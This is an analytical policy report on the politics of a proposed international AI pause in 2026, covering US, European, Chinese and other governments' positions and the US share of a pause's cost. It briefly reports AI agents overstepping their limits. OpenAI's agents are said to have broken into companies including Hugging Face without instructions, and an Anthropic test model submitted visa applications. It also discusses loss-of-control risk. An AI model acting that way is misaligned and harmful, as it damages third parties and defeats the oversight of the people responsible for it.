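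Trump's position on China is less clear. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that before his summit with President Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two governments were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had turned down wider cooperation despite progress at the summit. These positions are compatible, because a channel lets one government warn the other about an accident without either having to slow AI development, whereas joint work on safety could lead to shared limits.

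In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" and contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's stance. More than 20 mostly European leaders had called for binding safety measures before the speech, though China did not endorse that call either.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

A week after the speech, Trump met the heads of the leading companies and announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frontier safety policies, did not sign it.

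Each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Its oversight staff are to have enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors are to check that the controls work, and an independent board committee is to review progress reports.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. An auditor has little reason to deliver bad news if the company picks and pays the auditor and may keep the report private. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the agreement was only a start.

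The accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

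The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines and still train and release a model that its auditor had never examined.

The pledges were still voluntary in early December, and it is unclear whether the government will go further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, but Duball described it as a stopgap and wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

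### The cost to the United States

Trump's promise not to stifle growth is a loose form of the argument about cost. Several of the people who run the American AI companies have asked to go slower, which weakens that argument.

According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Altman and Amodei were due to brief the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. These executives know how a slowdown would hurt their companies and have strong reason to avoid a pointless one.

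Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. These objections are hard to reconcile, because regulation that protected the companies from competition would harm them less than Trump suggests. If regulation would ruin them, their request for it is unusually good evidence that they are worried.

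Sacks has the better case, since a large company can afford audits and paperwork more easily than a small one. He also noted that the companies could face huge claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so their motives need not be altruistic. But selfish motives don't make the danger less real, and fear of being sued for a disaster is a sensible reason to try to prevent one.

He advised the companies to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". They were asking for an assurance that competitors would slow down too, which his advice did not address. When Anthropic later delayed a model by itself, forecasters expected the delay to gain only a few days.

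Supporters of a pause shouldn't infer too much from the executives' support, because a slowdown that American companies help to design is very different from an order that begins with a safety institute's finding in London or Tokyo. The executives also don't speak for everyone who would lose money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the fears are overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could hurt its sales even if the developers welcomed it.

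Another weakness of the argument is that it covers only the harm from stopping. The United States would also suffer if its own models went wrong, and it may suffer first. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models based in New York.

### The race with China

The argument about China is more widely shared. Amodei and even MIRI's researchers accept some version of it.

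The argument that a pause would help China is strong against a pause that binds only American companies. It works against a pause that also binds Chinese companies only if China would refuse to join or would cheat. The administration has done little to find out whether China would, and by rejecting cooperation on safety, Trump gives up one way to learn. He may be right that talks would fail, or that China would use them to slow the United States down. But American reluctance is part of the reason no agreement exists, so the lack of one doesn't prove that an agreement is impossible.

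Trump's confidence about the American lead is also hard to reconcile with the argument. A country that is ahead "by a lot" could stop for a month or two and still be ahead. The risk of losing the lead is much greater if it is only a few months, as AISI's comparison of hacking ability suggests. On that evidence, the United States might keep its lead through a pause of several weeks, but it would not keep it through a year-long pause unless China stopped as well.

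"Whoever wins AI, wins" is also true only if the winner can control what it has built. People who fear a loss of control argue that the first country to build a system nobody can control would gain nothing by being first, and that other countries would be no safer for having lost the race. People who think this outcome very unlikely will still want to race, so the disagreement over China is partly about the size of the risk, which Trump dismissed as a "hoax".

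### Who would pay for a mistake

Trump does not explain in his speech why foreign control would be worse than American control. The best explanation is a conflict of interest, since the officials who call a pause may work for a government that would lose very little if the pause proved unnecessary.

Suppose a pause would cost the world $100 billion and prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The pause is worth its price if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $10 trillion is $100 billion. A government that counts only its own gains and losses will instead want a pause when the chance of disaster, multiplied by its share of the harm, exceeds its share of the cost.

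The figures below are invented to show how this works. The host country is where the developer is based, and the other country has no frontier developer.

| | Cost of the pause | Harm from the disaster | Wants a pause when the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 per cent |
| **Host country** | $80 billion | $2.5 trillion | 3.2 per cent |
| **Other country** | $1 billion | $300 billion | 0.33 per cent |

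If the chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent, the other country wants a pause that would do the world more harm than good, and if it is 2 per cent, the host country refuses a pause that the world needs. Both governments are weighing their own interests honestly and correctly, but they will disagree over a wide range of risks even if they accept the same test results.

The American complaint is therefore reasonable, especially since a government that hopes to build up its own AI industry might welcome a pause that gave its companies time to catch up. But the United States also has an interest in its own industry, which makes it likely to stop its companies too late. The US centre's official tasks include resisting foreign regulation, so other governments have some reason to doubt that it would be quick to find an American model too dangerous.

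Aviation has already had a dispute of this kind. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the US regulator did. The foreign regulators turned out to be right, although each acted only in its own airspace, a much smaller power than ordering a company to stop production. The case shows that the host country's regulator can be slower to act than foreign ones, but not that foreign regulators usually judge better.

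Other countries would also lose more from a pause than the complaint implies. Their businesses and hospitals use American models, and their investors own shares in American companies. In the example, raising the other country's share of the cost from $1 billion to $3 billion would remove its bias, because its threshold would then be 1 per cent, the same as the world's. A treaty could do this by requiring members to compensate the host country for a pause, each in proportion to the harm it expected to avoid. Every government would then have a reason to call a pause at the right time, although agreeing on the shares would be very difficult.

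A simpler remedy might be to let foreign institutes trigger a short pause but require the host country's agreement to extend it. That would limit the damage from a false alarm and still give the other institutes time to present their evidence. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the United States would have to join before any finding could bind its companies, and it could negotiate terms like these first. Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" applies more to a body imposed on the United States than to one whose rules it had helped to write.

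### Whether American law is enough

Trump told the UN that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, which he said had already acted on the subject "very powerfully". He did not name a case. After the accord, he said the FBI and the CIA could also deal with misuse.

The best evidence for his view is the government's action against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 12 June export-control directive that blocked access for anyone who was not a US citizen. Garekar calls it a ban of a couple of weeks and says officials feared that people could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. No AI safety institute has had that much power over a frontier model.

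But the government used export law because it had no law on AI safety. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a danger that arises inside the developer's own data centre. A company can also keep training its next model while a ban on the current one is in force. The episode shows that the US government can restrict a model quickly when it wants to. It is still unclear what result would lead officials to do so again, and how a company could challenge them.

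Criminal law has a different weakness because prosecutors usually act after the harm is done. That may be enough for fraud, but it doesn't help with a pathogen that has already spread. It is also unclear how existing law treats an AI agent that attacks someone without instructions. The plaintiffs in a California class action over the Hugging Face break-in argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. Sacks may be right that the companies face large claims, but until courts decide such cases, nobody knows how strong a deterrent those claims will be.

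The government has some ways to examine models before release. The US centre's testing agreements now extend to Google DeepMind and xAI. In June Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, which De Mooy (2026) examines in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Under the order, a group led by the National Security Agency was to draft a framework giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had earlier spoken of releasing models only once "proven safe", but the final order left participation voluntary.

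Some states have gone further than Congress, but they have not created a power to pause AI development. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Of the three, only Illinois requires third-party evaluation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included a shutdown provision.

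The Trump administration has tried to weaken even these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override them. The claim that American law is adequate is less convincing because the administration is trying to remove much of the law that deals with frontier models.

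The Super Intelligence Force may yet become a real supervisor. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its first "action" followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). This suggests that the force responds to incidents after they happen, whereas a pause would require it to act on evidence of what a model might do.

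### Opposition at home and the new Congress

Trump has many American critics, but they want different things. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He complained that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The developers have the same conflict of interest as the host country, on a smaller scale.

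Other critics mainly want to know what the government is doing. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of American organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models so that Congress could draw on it when writing a law. Without seeing the rules, neither the public nor the foreign governments that Washington asks to trust its judgement can tell whether officials are following them.

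In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions open.

These critics mostly want stronger American rules. A politician could easily support such rules and still campaign against accepting a decision by an international body.

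In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and take control in January 2027. The old Congress had achieved little on AI. In September the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress could use these to obtain the unpublished framework and question company executives under oath about their own tests.

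Legislation is harder. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The bill to put the US centre into law will lapse unless it passes before the old Congress ends in January, so supporters may have to start again. They might do better to attach money or testing powers to a spending bill that Trump would find awkward to veto.

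The new majority would have even less power to bring about an international pause. Under the US Constitution, the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds vote. Congress could pay for research into how to verify an agreement or urge Trump to open talks with China, but it could not make him sign an agreement, and his term runs until January 2029.

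## What other governments want and what they fear

Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejected any international scheme to control AI. Many other leaders who spoke that week wanted some control, but they mostly asked for tests, shared standards and better information, which are far less than a pause. Compulsory tests would burden their countries little and would give their officials information that they now get only if an American company agrees. Backing a pause would be harder for most governments, because they would have to ask the United States to stop its leading companies while needing something from Washington themselves.

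### Two joint statements

On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, Norway and Finland launched an appeal with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

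That last request comes nearest to a pause, because a meeting of states would be a natural place to agree on one. But the signatories did not promise to create the institution or to stop anything once it met. They also did not say what should happen to a model that fails its tests. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the United States and China were still not among them.

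President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced a second statement, the Paris declaration. The first signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) include six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI were not on that list.

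The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that other countries can compare them. This could partly fill a gap in the Network's best practice document, which does not cover how to interpret a result.

The companies also promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". For a training run in California, the competent authority is presumably American, so the declaration leaves the United States in charge. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms as well, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. A shutdown mechanism lets a company switch off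 a model, but a pause also requires someone with the authority to make the company use it.

The Network's ten members divided over both statements:

| Network member | First signatory of the September call | First signatory of the Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | Yes | No |
| **Canada** | Yes | Yes |
| **European Union** | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |
| **France** | No | Yes |
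| **Japan** | No | No |
| **Kenya** | Yes | No |
| **Singapore** | Yes | No |
| **South Korea** | No | No |
| **United Kingdom** | No | No |
| **United States** | No | No |

Both statements stayed open to new signatures, so a country's absence from the first list does not mean it refused to sign. But the absences do suggest that running an AI safety institute and wanting international control of AI are fairly separate. Norway and Finland, which led the September call, are not members of the Network in their own right.

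### The United Kingdom

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July, spoke at the UN a few hours after Trump. He said that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and that elected governments must make them (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham promised to use it to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that he offered to bring in new laws if needed to protect the British people.

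The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as saying that the standards should secure the transparency and access Britain needs to improve its preparedness and make sure that AI develops safely. AISI still depends on the companies' permission, and that same month it lost its early access for 17 days. A standard that guaranteed access would end this dependence without Burnham having to ask the United States to stop anything.

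Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that he presented Britain as an "honest broker" because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU and works with China, India and Brazil. Critics wanted him to sign the Norwegian and Finnish call, but he replied that his G20 plan could include proposals like it. A G20 agreement could cover nearly every frontier developer, since the United States and China are both members. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block whatever he disliked. Norway and Finland could gather signatures quickly because they did not need Trump's.

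Burnham told the General Assembly that governments must heed the warnings about AI. Britain had taken a different tone a year earlier, in September 2025, when a British representative told the Security Council that there was "only one way forward", resilience, which meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025).

Britain has changed its language more than its commitments. In November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed that AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing infrastructure, defence and industrial policy, and expressly creates no legal obligations.

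Britain would gain a good deal if test results had consequences, because other governments would want to hear what its institute had found. It also has a lot to lose. In the speech that promised global standards, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Washington could slow that partnership or discourage companies from working with AISI. A pause would also affect Google DeepMind's staff in London. These interests probably explain why Burnham prefers a forum that includes the United States to a petition without it.

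### France and the European Union

Macron wants France to be able to examine other countries' models and to build its own. He told the General Assembly that countries should learn to audit models themselves instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He acknowledged the race to build frontier models and said France intended to take part. He asked for closer cooperation on the most sensitive uses, in space, defence and cybersecurity.

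France has tried to combine regulation and competition before. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, as Kraus recounts. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, arguing that self-regulation would let European companies compete. In the meantime, Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company.

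Judging by that record, French support for international rules may weaken once they would bind a French company. Where a pause sets its threshold would matter a lot to Macron. A pause that covered only the largest American models would give Mistral time to catch up, but the much lower threshold that MIRI's researchers propose would also stop any serious French attempt to build frontier models.

The European Commission has more legal power over AI models than any other body in the Network, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September call. The leaders of eight member states also signed, including Germany's, which had sided with France in 2023. Ireland signed too, although many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its government evidently did not expect support for testing to drive them away.

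European governments have more reason to worry about trade. In February 2025 Trump issued an order describing plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that harm American companies. He had already called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation", and his administration later lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. In the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, and the Swedish prime minister asked for a pause in introducing the AI Act's rules.

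American pressure explains only part of this. Kraus points out that France changed its mind before Trump returned to office. European leaders also feared that their own rules would leave their companies behind. This matters for a pause because a friendlier American president would remove the threat of tariffs, but European leaders would still want a European frontier developer.

### Macron's proposal for shared open models

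At the UN, Macron went beyond France's own plans and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build open-source frontier models, so that none had to become the vassal of a great power. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, calls this a "third way" and notes that AFP took the great powers to be the United States and China.

Burnham wants Britain to have guaranteed access to American models, whereas Macron wants France to rely on them less. A country with a good model of its own would not have to fear Washington or a California company cutting off its hospitals, army or safety institute. A shared model would also let institutes study all of a frontier system, including its weights and training records, without asking permission.

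The proposal conflicts with a pause because it would add another developer for the pause to cover. To use invented numbers, if each developer independently had a 95 per cent chance of obeying a pause, the chance that all of them obeyed would be about 77 per cent with five developers and about 66 per cent with eight. A project owned by governments might be more reliable than a private company because its owners could stop paying for the computers, but it might have dozens of owners, all of whom would have to agree to stop.

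Publishing a model's weights creates a more serious problem. If an institute later found the model dangerous, a pause could stop work on its successor but could not recall the copies. A closed model stays on its developer's computers unless someone steals it. An open frontier project would therefore need to do its most thorough testing before release.

A shared project would start behind the American companies, so its members would have little reason to want a pause that also applied to them before they had caught up. They might happily support a pause that applied only to the leading companies, and the US government has grounds to suspect such a conflict of interest.

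On the other hand, the project could make its members fairer judges of whether to pause. If France had billions of euros invested in a model that a pause would stop, it would have to weigh that loss before calling for one. It might then become as reluctant to pause as the United States, but American officials could no longer complain that France was risking only other people's money.

Europe has begun to build AI capacity. On 2 December, the day of the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), it launched EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance "sovereign" AI research, meaning research under European control. This is narrower than Macron's idea at the UN, which was open to countries outside Europe and aimed at a finished frontier model.

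### China

A pause would affect China directly, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI would have to stop too. China did not join the September call. In September 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, asked the UN for closer cooperation and new institutions for governing AI, and rejected protectionism, according to *Li Qiang at the U.N* (Edwards, 2025). Two months earlier, he had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping did not attend the 2026 assembly and sent Vice-President Han Zheng, according to *미 “규제 반대”·유럽 “제3의 길”…유엔 달군 AI 패권 전쟁* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026).

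China does not belong to the Network, so a new institution would give it a say that it lacks today. But China could support such an institution and still oppose a pause, and it could want the institution mainly to help write the rules for everyone else.

China's interest in a pause depends on who else would stop. Chinese companies are several months behind American ones and could catch up, without giving anything up, if only the Americans stopped. They would fall further behind if they stopped alone, so Beijing has no reason to go first. A pause that binds both countries is the difficult case.

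A joint pause would stop the Americans from pulling further ahead, but it would also keep China in second place. Chinese officials who expect to catch up would see it as a trap, and AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed would strengthen their expectation. Officials who expect the American lead to grow, perhaps because American companies have more and better chips, would have more reason to accept. Either group might also want a pause because it feared the technology itself, since a runaway system would harm China even if Americans had built it.

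China would probably ask for something in return. Li's complaint about protectionism suggests that its requests would include looser American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. Washington would find that hard to grant, because the chips would help Chinese companies as soon as the pause ended. China would also have to admit inspectors to its data centres. If the pause covered releases, Chinese companies could no longer publish the weights of their newest models, which have won them users abroad.

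There is some evidence that China will accept a limit when the United States accepts the same one. Kraus recalls that President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to limit the role of AI in nuclear decisions. China also supported the first major General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States had introduced. Neither step required China to give up a commercial product or let foreigners check its computers, so these steps show that China is willing to make reciprocal promises but show little about whether it would accept a pause.

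### Other members of the Network

Canada was the only member of the Network among the first signatories of both statements. Signing was risky because Trump has talked of annexing the country and has used tariffs freely. The Canadian developer Cohere also signed the Paris declaration. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, may have judged that standards written with allies were safer for a middle-sized country than rules made in Washington alone.

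Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put this worry in general terms when he told the General Assembly that the UN's mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). Australia has no frontier developer to protect, so a pause would mainly delay its access to better models. But it relies on the United States for its defence, so it has good reason to ask for a say in decisions about American companies without demanding that they stop.

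Singapore and Kenya also signed the September call, which advocated access to trusted evaluation for countries in every region and warned against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. A pause could narrow or widen that gap. It would give poorer countries time to adopt existing models, but it would also delay cheaper and better ones that they might need more than rich countries do.

South Korea and Japan stayed off both first lists. President Lee Jae Myung warned in his UN speech that AI could deepen inequality, and promised a global AI hub in South Korea that would apply the technology to problems such as climate change and food security. South Korea has direct commercial reasons to be careful, because Naver develops models there and Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need. A long pause in training could hurt South Korean exports even if it didn't stop any South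 Korean model.

Japan and South Korea had already chosen a light approach to regulating AI at home. In 2025 Japan passed a law to promote AI, while commentators described South Korea's law as far friendlier to innovation than the EU's, according to Kraus. South Korea nevertheless hosted the Network's meeting in July 2026, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI signed the Paris declaration although Japan's government did not. Officials in both countries seem content to help measure the risks without saying publicly who should act on the results.

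### Brazil and other countries outside the Network

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil used stronger words than most leaders at the UN. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. He said that failing to regulate the companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission".

Lula was mainly objecting to the power of a few foreign companies. A pause would leave that power intact, since the same companies would still own the best models when the pause ended. Brazil might gain more from rules on competition, data and liability, which its own legislature can pass. Brazil was not among the first signatories of the September call.

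Brazil has also faced American retaliation. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on many Brazilian goods, partly because of how Brazil had treated American social media companies. Brazil may therefore prefer to act with many other countries through the UN rather than confront an American company alone.

South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates did sign the call. The Emirates are unusual because they have their own developer, G42, and depend on American chips for their plans to become an AI centre. Their foreign minister probably would not have signed if he had expected Washington to cut off the supply in response. His signature, like Ireland's, suggests that governments see little risk in asking for tests and standards. It is weak evidence that they would support a pause, which would be much riskier for them.

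### The Secretary-General's framework

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has come closer than most national leaders to the reasoning behind a pause. On 16 September he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. He warned that isolated voluntary pauses, which nobody can verify and companies apply unevenly, would not solve the problem. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who thinks development should slow when the risks grow too great needs "more than good intentions".

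The following week he proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight. He compared AI to nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rival powers recognised that they had to manage a shared danger. He also wanted the leading countries to share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Guterres's remark about slowing down is conditional, and a risk management framework could mean anything from common reporting forms to inspectors who can close a data centre. As UN Secretary-General, he has no authority over companies or states, and his term ends in December 2026. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

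The UN could build on two modest bodies that the General Assembly created in 2025: an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. They could give countries without an institute a common account of the evidence, but neither tests models before release as AISI does.

### Support for a binding pause

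No government endorsed a binding pause in the September call, and press accounts of the UN speeches mention no such demand. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closest when he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). He did not propose a way to enforce that pace.

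Supporters of a treaty could still treat the call as a first step. Mandatory tests would produce the evidence needed to decide on a pause, and an institution that met when models crossed a threshold could later gain the power to stop them. A government might also avoid mentioning a pause in public because it sees no chance that the United States would agree. But these are guesses about what governments might accept later, and many of the signatories also want more AI in their own countries.

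Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a dangerous model's training, which goes further than anything in the September call. Foreign leaders could have endorsed such a power without claiming any authority over American companies, but the call does not mention it.

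## How much of the cost of a pause would fall on the United States

Judging by revenue and market value, American companies would bear roughly nine-tenths of what a pause would cost the leading AI developers. The United States would bear a smaller share of the total cost, perhaps two-thirds, because chip makers and users in other countries would also bear some of it.

### The American share of the industry

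The American share of the cost, estimated by counting companies, depends on which companies count as frontier developers. METR's list of developers with frontier safety policies is 75 per cent American, but adding DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI lowers the share to 60 per cent. If the frontier includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share is 100 per cent.

Stanford University's annual AI Index recorded 50 notable American models for 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, according to The Next Web (2026). *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a summary by Data Party THU, gives China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom one each. The American share of these models is therefore about 56 per cent, but this count treats a model that earns billions of dollars the same as one that hardly anyone uses.

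Computing power is a better guide to who could train the next frontier model. The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. Yam News, citing the same research, reported that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

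The Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China publishes so little.

A country's share of computing power also doesn't measure its share of the loss. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent their chips, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than frontier developers. The chips would keep some of their value during a pause in training, since their owners could still run existing models on them.

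Revenue is a closer measure of what a pause would put at risk. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated annual recurring revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, for the main American and Chinese developers. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives the estimates as $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $4 billion for ByteDance, the highest of the Chinese developers. Z.ai told its investors it was earning $1.8 billion. Seven Chinese developers together earned $10.7 billion, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). On these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI account for 91 per cent of the nine companies' combined revenue.

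The two American figures are not strictly comparable because, as Epoch AI explains, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue when a customer buys access through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. The difference hardly affects the American share, which would still be about 89 per cent if Anthropic's figure were a third lower. Including Google, Meta and xAI, which the comparison leaves out, would raise the share.

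A more serious problem is that revenue understates how much people use Chinese models. Anyone can host a model once its weights are public, so other companies receive much of what customers spend on these models. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports an Epoch AI estimate that only about 8 per cent of spending on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. If all of DeepSeek's revenue came from selling access to its models, total spending on them would be about twelve times that revenue, or between $6 billion and $12 billion. Counting that money as Chinese would lower the American share to between 83 and 86 per cent.

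The American share is similar when measured by market value instead of revenue. Rhodium puts OpenAI's value at 34 times its revenue and Anthropic's at 21 times, which makes each worth almost $1.4 trillion. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are together worth about $200 billion, so the two American companies account for roughly 93 per cent of the five companies' combined value. This comparison excludes Google, ByteDance and Alibaba because most of their value comes from other businesses.

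| Measure | American share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers with a frontier safety policy** | 75 per cent | Chinese developers |
| **Notable models of 2025** | About 56 per cent | How large or widely used each model is |
| **AI computing power acquired since 2022** | 72 per cent | Who uses the chips and for what |
| **Developers' revenue, 2026** | About 91 per cent | Google, and Chinese models that other companies host |
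| **Developers' market value, 2026** | About 93 per cent | Companies with other large businesses |

The loss to investors could be much larger than the missing sales. A company worth 34 times its revenue is valuable mainly because people expect it to grow, and a pause would make that growth less certain. A 10 per cent fall in the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost their owners about $270 billion. The same fall would cost the owners of the three Chinese companies about $20 billion.

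Debt adds to the American risk. According to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, five large American technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, raised a net $163 billion through debt in the first half of 2026, while the cash left over from their businesses fell to $14 billion. They would have to repay that debt even if a pause delayed the income they were counting on. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and on selling shares, and state funds supply about a quarter of the direct investment.

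The popular comparison of private investment exaggerates how much more the United States spends on AI than China. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1, but these figures leave out much of the spending by governments and by large companies on their own data centres. Rhodium Group expects China to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion for American data centres, a ratio of less than 6 to 1.

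### How the threshold changes the count

The American share of the developers that a pause would stop depends on the pause's compute threshold. Epoch AI has listed 33 models, released or in training by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Sorting them by developer and country shows roughly whom a pause at that threshold would affect.

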